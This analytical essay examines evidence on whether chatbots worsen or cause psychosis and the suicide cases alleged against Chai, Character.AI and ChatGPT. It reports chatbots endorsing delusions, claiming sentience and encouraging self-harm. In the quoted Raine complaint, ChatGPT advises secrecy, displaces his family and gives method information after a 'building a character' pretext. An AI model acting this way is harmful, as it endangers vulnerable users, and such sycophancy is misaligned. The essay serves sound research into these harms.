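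A user's delusion may itself make a model less likely to intervene. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares matched conversations in which the user is distressed in both but deluded in only one. In its opening example, a model identifies the danger and intervenes when the user is not deluded, but treats self-harm as meaningful and does not intervene when the user is deluded.

Many chatbots now keep notes about a user and add them to the context of later chats, so starting a new chat may not remove the influence of earlier ones. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial memory systems for language models in *Recalling Too Well*. They generated conversations in which a user voiced a misconception, let each system select what to store, and then asked the model a related question. They counted how often the model adopted the user's error on questions it had answered correctly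 without any history.

On moral questions with widely agreed answers, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7 per cent of the time when it had the full earlier conversation, and 41.2 per cent of the time when it had notes from a system called Mem0, although the notes averaged only 47 tokens. On science and medicine, the rate rose much less, from 1.1 to 3.5 per cent.

The likely cause is that Mem0 tended to keep the user's claim in its notes and drop the assistant's correction, so it made almost no difference in the tests whether the assistant had supported the misconception or argued against it. The rate fell from 42.1 to 6.9 per cent when the user accepted the correction, but someone with a delusion is unlikely to do that. A chatbot could object to a delusion in one conversation and have only the delusion in its notes for the next. The tests used invented conversations and did not cover ChatGPT's own memory,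 which may work differently.

Evidence from real users supports this for some models but not all. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks and condensed each student's chats into a memory profile. Adding the profile to requests for personal advice made Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers 45 per cent more sycophantic and Claude Sonnet 4's 33 per cent more. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar spread across 14 models when they placed a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points on average, with a rise of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Some models hardly react to a profile, so developers can evidently offer memory without much extra sycophancy.

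### What the chat logs contain

The study by Moore and colleagues is the best source on how often these things happen in an actual spiral, which experiments with invented users can't show. Its 19 users had 4,761 conversations with chatbots. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Where the logs identified the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

The researchers defined 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message. The codes cover sycophancy, delusional content, relationships, mental health and harm. A language model read each message with the ones just before it, scored from 0 to 10 how strongly the message fitted a code, and quoted the words it based the score on. The main rates are averages across the 19 users, so the heaviest user, with 121,415 messages, does not dominate the results.

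By this count, 15.5 per cent of users' messages showed delusional thinking. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent. They summarised what the user had just said, the restating step of the loop, in 36.3 per cent. More than 70 per cent of chatbot messages contained some form of sycophancy, but this category includes encouragement and summaries, which are common in harmless chats too. The study has no ordinary conversations for comparison, so it is unclear how far above normal these rates are.

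Agreement with human raters was also much higher than the overall rate for some labels and much lower for others. In the sample the researchers checked by hand, the labelling model marked 14 messages as claims of sentience, and most human raters agreed with 13 of those labels. It marked 13 messages as attributing grand significance, and most raters agreed with only four. The figure for sentience is therefore fairly reliable, but the figure for grand significance may be far too high.

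Two researchers read every message that the model had marked as suicidal and confirmed 69. Within the next three messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2 per cent of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent, or roughly seven cases. The true number may well be lower, because nobody checked every chatbot reply this way, and in a hand-checked sample, a majority of raters agreed with the label on only three of the ten messages marked as facilitating self-harm. Even so, one of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot, and the failure to discourage self-harm or point to outside help in over 40 per cent of cases is serious in itself.

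The responses to violent thoughts look worse. Across 82 such messages, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence in 33.3 per cent of cases and discouraged it in 16.7 per cent. But the labels for these replies are just as unreliable, and only two users wrote five or more of the messages, so these percentages may reflect a couple of very unusual conversations.

Fifteen of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. After a user did so, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at the same relative point in a conversation.

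Romantic messages could predict long conversations without prolonging them. Suppose romance has no effect on length but tends not to come up in the first hundred messages. Almost all romantic messages would then come from long conversations, where more messages usually remain. Halfway through a chat of 2,000 messages there are 1,000 still to come, compared with ten in a chat of 20. Claims of sentience pose the same problem. There could also be a common cause, since a lonely or manic user might both fall in love with a chatbot and stay up all night talking to it.

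### A model of mutual influence

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, try to make more of the same logs by using the order of the messages. They ask whether a delusional message from one side makes delusional messages from either side more likely later on. Their model uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a message endorses a delusion. With H for the human and C for the chatbot:

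human's next message: log-odds = a_H + b_CH × z_CH + b_HH × z_HH

chatbot's next message: log-odds = a_C + b_HC × z_HC + b_CC × z_CC

The a terms set the starting level for each side. Each z is a running total of one side's past delusional messages, and each b is the weight of that total. In the subscripts, the source of the influence comes first, so b_HC is the human's influence on the chatbot. The totals fade with every turn:

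new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + number of new delusional messages)

A large λ means that the influence fades quickly. Fitting the model to the logs gave average starting levels of −2.98 for the human and −2.57 for the chatbot, and these values for the four kinds of influence:

| Influence | Weight (b) | Fading rate (λ) | Turns until half is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human on chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 |
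| Chatbot on human | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Human on self | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 |
| Chatbot on self | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 |

At the start of a conversation, the chatbot has a 7 per cent chance of endorsing a delusion (log-odds of −2.57). If the user then sends one delusional message, the total z_HC becomes e^(−1.51), or 0.22, which adds 5.68 × 0.22 = 1.25 to the log-odds and raises the chance to 21 per cent. If the chatbot endorses the delusion, the user's next message has a 16 per cent chance of being delusional, compared with 10 per cent if it does not. If that message is delusional too, the chatbot's second reply has a 48 per cent chance of endorsing the delusion.

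Over a longer stretch of conversation, the chatbot's own past replies influence its next reply more than the user's messages do. After ten delusional messages in a row from the user, with no endorsement from the chatbot, the chance that its next reply endorses a delusion is only 28 per cent, because each message's influence fades quickly. After ten endorsing replies in a row, the chance is 77 per cent, even if the user has written nothing delusional during that time. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel. If they are right, a chatbot that merely stopped echoing its users would still have trouble dropping a delusion it had already endorsed.

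They also fitted a version in which chatbots don't influence users and only echo what they already believe. It matched the logs much less well, and the difference was far too large to be chance. So knowing a chatbot's endorsements improves predictions of what the user will write next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages.

The researchers acknowledge, though, that prediction doesn't establish causation. When a conversation turns to the user's theory of everything, both sides may produce delusional messages until the subject changes, and the predictive model would count this as influence. A developing manic episode could similarly cause a run of delusional messages from the user. The labelling model also received the three preceding messages along with each one it labelled, so one delusional message may have affected the labels of its neighbours. The predictive model leaves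 out the effect of corrections, and it resets every total to zero when a new chat begins, so it can't account for memory across chats.

There is experimental evidence that context and memory make chatbots more agreeable, but the evidence that their agreement makes real users more deluded still comes mainly from correlations and individual cases. Researchers can test a model without harming anyone, by replaying a conversation log to it with or without the chatbot's earlier endorsements. An experiment that varied the chatbot's replies to people who were becoming deluded would settle much of the remaining uncertainty, but it would be unethical.

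## Whether chatbots cause psychosis

Journalists and lawyers often write that chatbots "induce" psychosis, but they may be making any of five claims, each of which needs different evidence. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) uses "AI-induced psychosis" for the findings of a study whose researchers wrote that their design could not establish causation.

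### Five meanings of "induce"

Each claim compares what happened with what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot. Nobody can observe the alternative, so researchers have to estimate it from other people.

| The chatbot... | Without it, the person would have... | Evidence the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| caused the illness | never become psychotic | More first episodes among users than among similar non-users, with no shortfall in later years |
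| brought it forward | become psychotic later | More first episodes among users at first, then fewer |
| worsened it | had a milder or shorter illness | Longer or more severe episodes when a chatbot agrees with a patient than when it does not |
| shaped its content | had a similar illness with other delusions | Logs in which the chatbot introduced ideas that the person came to believe |
| was merely present | had the same illness | The same rate and course of illness in users and similar non-users |

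Only long follow-up can show whether a chatbot caused an illness or made it start earlier than it otherwise would have, because the two look identical for years. An earlier start is still a serious harm, since someone who becomes psychotic at 19 instead of 29 may never finish a degree. The content of a delusion can matter too, since a delusion about a poisoner in the house puts other people at more risk than one about faster-than-light travel.

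*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the Vanderbilt records study, sorts its 28 cases of AI psychosis in a similar way. Besides the 18 patients whose symptoms the chatbot had amplified, it counts six whose delusions had come to be about the chatbot and three for whom the chatbot was a "catalyst", meaning that it set off new symptoms in someone previously healthy. One case fitted no category. The catalyst category does not distinguish between causing an illness and hastening one that would have developed anyway. The raters put nobody in another category, for chatbots that develop a harmful story together with the user. That is surprising, given how often this happens in published chat logs, but the raters worked from clinicians' notes, which seldom record who introduced an idea.

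### How many cases would occur by chance

Many ChatGPT users would develop psychosis even if chatbots were harmless. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and estimated that 26.6 people per 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If they fell ill at the pooled rate, the expected number is:

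800,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 213,000 first episodes a year

This is about 4,100 a week. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the pooled rate, 22.0 to 31.7, gives a range of 176,000 to 254,000 a year. The true number could lie well outside this range, because rates varied greatly between studies and most studies came from Europe. The rate also depends on age. *External validation of a prognostic model to improve prediction of psychosis* analysed two sets of primary-care records, and men aged about 21 to 40 had 96.1 new cases per 100,000 a year in one set and 50.7 in the other. If ChatGPT's users are younger than the general population, chance alone would produce more cases than the pooled rate suggests.

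Most of these people would not have been heavy chatbot users. But suppose 1 per cent of users, or 8 million people, talk to ChatGPT for hours a day. Even if ChatGPT had no effect, about 2,100 of them would have a first psychotic episode each year, and some of their logs would contain grandiose messages and agreeable replies. By April 2026 the Human Line Project had collected 376 self-reported psychiatric emergencies across all chatbots, according to the Pulitzer Center. Coincidence alone could produce several times that many cases, so the number of known cases does not by itself show that chatbots cause psychosis.

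A real effect could also go unnoticed. If heavy use doubled the risk for those 8 million people, it would cause another 2,100 episodes a year but raise the total among all users by only 1 per cent. Such a change would be hard to detect in national statistics, especially where rates are already changing. A cohort study from Ontario suggests that psychotic disorders are becoming more common in younger generations. Scimex's *Psychosis rates may be climbing among younger generations* (2026) reports that one of the study's researchers, Dr Myran, considers drug use a leading possible reason. Simply comparing rates before and after the launch of ChatGPT would mix any effect of chatbots with trends like this one.

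### What the companies have counted

The most widely quoted number comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, and in 0.01 per cent of messages. OpenAI counted users with possible signs, not first episodes, so comparing its figure with the 4,100 first episodes expected in a week doesn't show that ChatGPT multiplies the risk more than a hundredfold.

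But the 4,100 are all new cases, whereas OpenAI's figure includes people who have been ill for years. At the pooled rate, about 2.1 million of the 800 million users would have had a first episode in the previous ten years. Psychosis often returns, so 560,000 people with possible signs would not be surprising even if ChatGPT had made none of them ill. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because it would count many of the same people repeatedly.

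Some of the 560,000 may not be ill. OpenAI says its system has to tolerate false positives to find enough real cases, and compares it to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 users had real signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system caught all of them but also wrongly flagged 6 in 10,000 of the others. It would flag 0.07 per cent of users, and six out of seven of those would be false alarms. OpenAI's system could also miss people who never mention their delusions to ChatGPT. OpenAI called the estimate an initial one that might change materially. The company has not disclosed how it detects delusions, and members of its own well-being council do not know how it arrived at the figure, the Pulitzer Center reports.

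OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Each group is about 1.2 million people, and the two partly overlap. These estimates don't show whether ChatGPT causes such problems, because OpenAI gave no comparison with similar people who use it differently or not at all.

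Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto analysed almost 1.5 million chats with Claude, counting conversations rather than people. They found "reality distortion" in one in 1,300 (roughly 1,150 conversations) and "action distortion", in which the AI pushes a user into doing something, in one in 6,000 (roughly 250), according to Futurism's *Psychosis Epidemic*. Reality distortion is a much broader category than the psychosis in that headline. The review criteria in the paper, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), cover the endorsement of conspiracy theories, but also invented citations, overconfident predictions and failure to correct a significant factual error, so a student who accepted a made-up reference might count. The text of a conversation also rarely shows what the user still believed a week later.

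### The case for causation

Better evidence comes from people who became psychotic with no history of psychosis. The Danish student is the clearest example. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, published by Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that a Vanderbilt psychologist told the *New York Times* about seven patients in one year, some with no history of mental illness, whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI.

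However, the absence of a history of psychosis is weaker evidence than it sounds, because everyone who has a first episode has, by definition, never had one before. Pierre and colleagues list risk factors that a quick interview can miss, including caffeine, cannabis, recent trauma, a family history of psychosis and a long-standing interest in the paranormal. People in a first episode may also have had earlier psychiatric problems. Most of the 28 Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis were in a first episode, but 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital and 25 had a history of psychiatric medication.

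A physical illness can make the cause of psychosis even harder to identify. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. It told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its replies to questions about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. She came to hospital with delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. She also had a low fever, a racing heart, fluctuating confusion and a week of cold symptoms with no sleep. Fever and confusion are reasons to look for a physical cause, and her doctors ordered extensive tests. Someone who read only the chat log would probably blame the chatbot.

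A relapse after someone returns to a chatbot can be persuasive evidence that the chatbot caused the psychosis. Doctors use similar reasoning when they suspect that a drug has caused a side effect. They may stop the drug, see whether the symptom clears, and occasionally restart it. Ms. A's second episode came after she had gone back to ChatGPT, but her medication and sleep had also changed, and Pierre and colleagues say the new delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. The Danish student's recovery doesn't fit this pattern well either, because his doctors recorded an improvement on the ward while he was still writing to ChatGPT, although he was hiding some of his symptoms.

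Psychosis tends to develop gradually, which makes it hard to tell from the logs whether a chatbot caused it. The chatbot's praise often precedes the crisis by weeks, which seems to favour causation, but someone in the early stages of psychosis may write longer, stranger and more personal messages before anyone else notices a change. In that case the illness would be driving the chatbot use, which is known as reverse causation. The Danish student's family dated the first marked change in him to about eight weeks before his admission, roughly a month after he uploaded his diary, but the upload might itself have been an early symptom. Reverse causation does not rule out harm, because someone who turns to a chatbot while becoming ill may still get worse because of its replies.

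The timing of many cases might help show whether chatbots cause psychosis, which individual histories cannot. Morrin and colleagues had the month of onset for 86 of their 185 reports, and most of these fell between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released its most sycophantic update to GPT-4o and introduced memory across chats. According to the Pulitzer Center, Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London and one of Morrin's co-authors, regards the weeks of that update as the clearest evidence yet that technology companies can shape what their users believe.

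Several other things could have produced the same cluster. ChatGPT was gaining users, so coincidental cases were increasing too. The Human Line Project collected the reports between August 2025 and February 2026, after a run of newspaper stories, and people are more likely to report recent events than those from two years earlier. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so it can't by itself account for six months of cases. The Vanderbilt records have a similar weakness. Of the 28 interactions, 24 (86 per cent) came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, in about 57 per cent of the period covered. Growing use and greater awareness among clinicians could explain much of the difference.

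### What psychiatrists conclude

Pierre and colleagues leave open whether chatbots can cause psychosis or only worsen it. They note that people have always worked new technology into their delusions, and that some of the recent coverage may reflect a moral panic. But they think ChatGPT's replies helped to form Ms. A's delusions, unlike a television, which is only a passive object of delusion for a patient who believes the newsreader is addressing him.

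Søren Østergaard is more confident. He told Aarhus University that enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That claim is about chatbots worsening an existing illness, but he goes further in the case of the Danish student, which he helped write up. He agrees with the student that the illness would not have happened without ChatGPT.

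The psychiatrist Keith Sakata takes the position in the title of Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they're probably making it worse*. He wants clinicians to ask about AI use as they ask about alcohol and sleep, because drinking and poor sleep can make psychosis worse. But heavy drinking and lost sleep can also bring on a first episode, so his comparison may support the idea that chatbots cause psychosis more than he intends.

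John Torous is the most sceptical of the four. He and other experts see no solid evidence that chatbots cause new-onset psychosis, whether or not the person was predisposed to it, according to an article carried by Awesome Capital (2025). *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, goes further and concludes that current evidence cannot establish even that chatbots worsen psychosis.

That is a reasonable standard for a general claim about chatbots, but it may be too strict for individual cases. When logs show chatbots telling frightened people that their delusions are true, the replies probably made at least some of those people worse. Chatbots have plausibly also set off some episodes that would otherwise have come later or not at all, but the evidence for this is much weaker, and nobody knows how many there have been.

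### Scott Alexander's survey

In Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate how common AI psychosis is by surveying his readers, without telling them the topic in advance. He asked whether they or any of their family, co-workers or 100 closest friends had shown signs of it. He took this to be about 150 people per respondent, so his 4,156 respondents covered some 623,400 people. They reported 77 cases, or about one in 8,000. Since chatbots had been popular for only a year or so, he rounded this to a yearly rate of 1 in 10,000.

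To check the method, he also asked respondents how many people close to them had an identical twin or were called Michael. The answers implied rates of 0.3 per cent for twins and 1.2 per cent for American Michaels, close to the true figures of 0.4 and 1.3 per cent. But people who know a friend's name may not know about the friend's psychosis. Respondents would also report a case only if they thought AI had something to do with it, which is the point in dispute.

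Alexander could classify 60 of the cases that seemed relevant. In 19 of them, the person already had a psychotic illness or bipolar disorder. Another 19 people had major risk factors such as drug use, and 16 had picked up odd ideas without becoming clearly psychotic. Only six had become fully psychotic with no known risk factors. He therefore estimated the strict rate, for people with no known risk factors, at 1 in 100,000 a year.

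The strict rate is about 4 per cent of the pooled incidence of psychosis, and coincidence might account for much of it. At the rate found by Jongsma and colleagues, about 166 of 623,400 people would have a first episode each year. If one in 20 of those 166 happened to be using a chatbot heavily, there would be about eight coincidental cases, roughly as many as the strict estimate implies, although some of the eight would have other risk factors. Alexander offers his figures only as orders of magnitude. They suggest that chatbots do not cause a large share of all psychosis, but they do not show that chatbots cause any of it.

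To explain how chatbots could cause psychosis, Alexander compares heavy chatbot use to folie à deux, in which a person who sees almost nobody else adopts the delusion of a psychotic companion. Separating the two usually cures the person who adopted the delusion, who tends to have few other symptoms. Allan Brooks fits this description fairly well, because he gave up his formula once another chatbot contradicted it. Ms. A and the Danish student both became severely agitated and needed hospital care, so the comparison doesn't fit them. For cases like theirs, Alexander suggests that a new belief can cause excitement and lost sleep, which bring on a full manic or psychotic episode in a predisposed person.

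### A study that could settle it

More case reports would show what can happen, but not how often or why. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, and researchers at Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to López González. This could show whether patients tend to get worse after particular chatbot replies. To find out whether users fall ill more often, researchers would also need logs from people who stayed well.

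*Childhood Adversities and Psychosis Across Populations* describes a European project on the causes of psychosis. Its researchers tried to identify every adult aged 18 to 64 who sought help for a first psychotic disorder in 17 areas of six countries, and compared those who took part with controls. A similar study of chatbots could collect chat logs from patients and controls and compare their use in the months before the patients' first symptoms. If 9 per cent of patients and 5 per cent of controls had been heavy users, for example, the odds of heavy use would be about 1.9 times as high among the patients. The researchers could adjust for drugs, sleep and family history, but they would still have trouble ruling out that early psychosis had led to the heavy use, because nobody can date the start of a psychosis exactly.

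A randomised trial would avoid that problem, and it would not require making any chatbot more sycophantic. A developer introducing a less sycophantic model could give it first to a random half of its heavy users, and to the rest three months later. With the users' consent, independent researchers would count first episodes of psychosis in their health records. Because chance would decide who got the new model first, the two groups should be similar in age, drug use and early symptoms.

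The trial would have to be very large. Suppose that the old model doubles the risk to 53.2 per 100,000 a year and the new one returns it to 26.6. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the trial would need about 350,000 heavy users in each group. If the old model raised the risk by only a fifth, the trial would need about 6.5 million in each group, or 13 million in total, which is more than the 8 million heavy users supposed earlier. If the group that kept the old model did have more first episodes, researchers could follow both groups for several more years. If that group then had fewer first episodes than the other, this would mean that the old model had mostly brought illnesses forward. If its total remained higher, this would mean that the old model had caused illnesses that people would otherwise have escaped.

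## Suicides in which a chatbot is said to have helped

A family bereaved by suicide wants to know how a chatbot affected one person, which a trial measuring average effects can't show. Chat logs provide part of the answer because they record what the chatbot wrote, sometimes up to the last hour. They can't establish whether the person would otherwise have lived, and suicide rarely has a single cause. Anyone having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans in the United Kingdom.

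### What "abetting" covers

To abet a suicide is to encourage it or help it happen. Lawyers and journalists use words such as "abetting" and "coaching" for at least five acts, and a chatbot may have done one of them without the others.

A chatbot encourages suicide when it approves of a plan, presents death as attractive or argues against a reason to live. Sympathy alone does not count, since a counsellor might also tell someone their pain is real. Giving information about suicide methods is a separate act, because a chatbot can do it without approving of suicide, for example when a user says the question is for a novel. Advising secrecy includes telling the person not to confide in others and helping to hide the signs of an attempt.

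A chatbot displaces other help when it presents itself as a better listener than family or friends. It can also displace help without belittling anyone, if the person confides in it and then feels less need to tell anyone else. A chatbot fails to interrupt when the conversation makes the danger plain and it keeps talking.

The seriousness of that omission depends on what the chatbot could have done instead. When most of these people died, ChatGPT could refuse a request, urge the user to get help or give a crisis line's number, but it could not contact anyone. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that a small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and could report an imminent threat to the police. The company did not report self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. That policy has some merit, since some people confide in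 a chatbot because it will tell nobody. But it meant that the only way to interrupt was with another message. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's online safety group, told Tuquero (2025) that naming a hotline and then carrying on "doesn't interrupt harmful engagement and overdependence".

| Person and chatbot | Main acts alleged or reported | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian man in his thirties, Eliza on the Chai app, 2023 | Encouraging, displacing other help, failing to interrupt | Widow's account, and a log that a newspaper reviewed |
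| Sewell Setzer III, 14, Character.AI, February 2024 | Encouraging, displacing other help, failing to interrupt | His mother's complaint |
| Sophie Rottenberg, 29, ChatGPT, February 2025 | Displacing other help, failing to interrupt, writing a note | A log of nearly 1,800 pages |
| Adam Raine, 16, ChatGPT, April 2025 | All five | His parents' complaint, parts of the log, OpenAI's answer |
| Zane Shamblin, 23, ChatGPT, July 2025 | Encouraging, failing to interrupt | His family's complaint |
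| Jonathan Gavalas, 36, Gemini, October 2025 | Encouraging, failing to interrupt | His father's complaint |
| Mathias Habib, 15, ChatGPT, April 2026 | Encouraging, failing to interrupt | His family's lawyers |

Writing a suicide note for someone is closest to encouragement, because it helps the person prepare and treats the decision as made, but it fits none of the five acts well.

### Two companion chatbots

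The Belgian newspaper La Libre called the man who used the Chai app "Pierre" to protect his two young children. According to The Brussels Times, he was a health researcher who had worried intensely about the climate for about two years before he found refuge in a chatbot named Eliza. It ran on GPT-J, an openly available language model. He talked to it more and more over the six weeks before his suicide.

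La Libre reviewed the conversations. The Markup (2023) recounts that Pierre came to believe that the chatbot Eliza and AI could solve the climate crisis, and that he raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would take care of the planet. The sacrifice seems to have been his own idea, but when he expressed suicidal thoughts, Eliza added a reward, writing that they would live together, "as one person, in paradise".

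His widow says he would still be alive without these conversations. But she understood what he and the chatbot had been writing only after his death, when she found the saved messages, according to her translated interview in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. His despair about the climate also began long before he used the app. The saved messages are better evidence for the narrower claim that Eliza encouraged him. De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) also supports that claim, reporting that the newspaper tried the same technology and found that it could encourage suicide.

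A co-founder of Chai Research told Vice that the company itself had worked to make the model "more emotional, fun and engaging", according to another report in the AI Incident Database. Chai then added a crisis feature. When Vice tested it again, the chatbot first tried to dissuade the tester from suicide, then supplied information about suicide methods. Two years later, OpenAI described the same sequence in its own product.

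Sewell Setzer III, who lived in Florida, grew deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged in her lawsuit that he became increasingly isolated. In his last conversations, after he had expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot allegedly asked him to "come home to me as soon as possible, my love". The company denied the allegations and later settled.

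In a love story, the message would be a request for an absent partner to return, but to a boy who has said he wants to die, "home" could mean death. A person playing the part would probably have remembered what he had said and stopped playing. The model was predicting how the character would continue the scene, and an affectionate invitation is a likely continuation. In an earlier exchange that the *New York Times* published, the character had told him not to talk about suicide and said it would not let him hurt himself. That reply also suited a devoted lover. If the role produced both messages, it protected him only when he stated his intention plainly.

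### What Adam Raine's parents allege

The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) alleges all five acts and quotes dozens of messages, many of them dated. Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. By late autumn he was writing to it about loneliness and the deaths of his grandmother and dog. In December he wrote that knowing he could end his life calmed him, and ChatGPT answered that many anxious people find solace in imagining an escape.

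His parents say ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with him by January 2025. By March he was using it for nearly four hours a day. The complaint lists four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April, and he described each to ChatGPT. He died on 11 April.

Some of the quoted replies were supportive. On 10 March, when he asked whether it considered him suicidal, ChatGPT said that what he described was suicidal ideation and told him that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to". Other replies approved of his plans. In April it called one of them "strangely coherent" and his timing symbolic. When he worried that his parents would blame themselves, it answered that this did not mean he owed them survival, and offered to help him write to them. The complaint's opening pages date that exchange to five days before his death, but its more detailed account dates it to 10 April,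 the day before he died.

The most damaging evidence concerns secrecy. After his second attempt, ChatGPT suggested how to hide a visible injury. He then tried to get his mother to notice it, but she said nothing. "You're not invisible to me," ChatGPT wrote. Three days later, it told him that for now it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. Minutes later, he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

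He had said plainly that he wanted someone to stop him. The lawyers left out some text between the two parts of that reply, which could matter if, for instance, it urged him to tell an adult. But elsewhere in the same exchange, ChatGPT offered to help him work out who he could safely tell and then added, "Or we can keep it just here, just us."

The complaint quotes only 39 words of a reply in which ChatGPT told Raine that his brother had met only the version of him that Raine let him see, whereas ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend. Tuquero, who obtained portions of the transcript from the family, reports that the full reply ran to 384 words. Tuquero also prints the preceding message, in which Raine wrote that his brother was "friends with what I show him" and that ChatGPT knew more about him. Raine had therefore drawn the contrast himself, and ChatGPT repeated it in warmer,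 more polished language. This makes the reply look less like an effort to turn him against his family and more like the restating that strengthens delusions, though it could still have isolated him.

According to the complaint, Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, about six times as often. The difference may be less serious than it sounds, because ChatGPT's replies tend to be long and the name of a suicide hotline contains the word. Its figures on detection are more informative. OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for harmful content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm. The rate rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

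In the final conversation, Raine asked practical questions about what he had prepared, and ChatGPT answered them and wrote that it knew what he was asking. It also referred to a date in August that he had given earlier. Having that date in its context may have made the danger look months away, although he had described four attempts in the previous three weeks. His parents have since amended their August 2025 complaint by filing *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*.

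### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied in court on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, as Insurance Journal (2025) reports. According to the filing, ChatGPT directed Raine to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it and, in his last weeks, that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and they had ignored him.

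OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint used "selective portions" of the chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December it reported that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, which suggests that his parents do not expect the unsealed part to defeat their case.

The complaint already concedes much of this. It mentions crisis resources, which it calls perfunctory, and "gentle suggestions to reach out for help". It also quotes Raine as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The two sides mainly disagree about what these facts mean.

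The exact number of warnings is less certain. *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* (Mukesh, 2025) reports that a *Washington Post* analysis of the account data counted 74 suicide warnings. OpenAI's larger figure includes directions to "trusted individuals", so it might include suggestions to talk to a parent that the newspaper did not count.

OpenAI's claim that people ignored his cries for help is harder to weigh, because the evidence is what a very unhappy boy told a chatbot about other people. One of those cries may have been when he wanted his mother to see his injury. If so, OpenAI is citing that episode as evidence that other people failed him. According to the complaint, ChatGPT had just advised him on hiding the injury, and it then deepened his sense that nobody else could see him.

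### How both accounts can be true

A transcript of several thousand messages can contain a hundred good replies and a smaller number of terrible ones, and the good replies do not make up for the terrible ones. If the 100 directions to seek help were spread evenly from the start of December to his death, they would come to about five a week, in months when his use rose to nearly four hours a day.

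On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI offered the explanation that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. OpenAI said ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages might give an answer that breaks its own rules. This fits how a model generates text. Each time it names a hotline and then resumes a warm conversation, the context gains another example of a warning that didn't change the conversation, and the next reply is likely to follow the same pattern.

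Conversation length can't explain everything, because the safeguard sometimes failed within a few messages. In one exchange in the complaint, ChatGPT first resisted a question about means of suicide and offered crisis resources, but answered after Raine said he was building a character. According to a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT had given him this idea by mentioning that it could provide such information for "writing or world-building". Raine's father later read the log and found repeated help-line messages, particularly where his son had asked for specifics.

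OpenAI's count of more than 100 shows that ChatGPT repeatedly pointed him towards help, but it also suggests that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger. He would have received more warnings the more often he asked about suicide, including in conversations where he eventually got the information anyway.

Another weakness was that the moderation system scored messages one at a time. According to the complaint, the final photograph he uploaded scored zero for self-harm risk, although months of conversation had made its meaning clear. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates intended to recognise danger that emerges over time.

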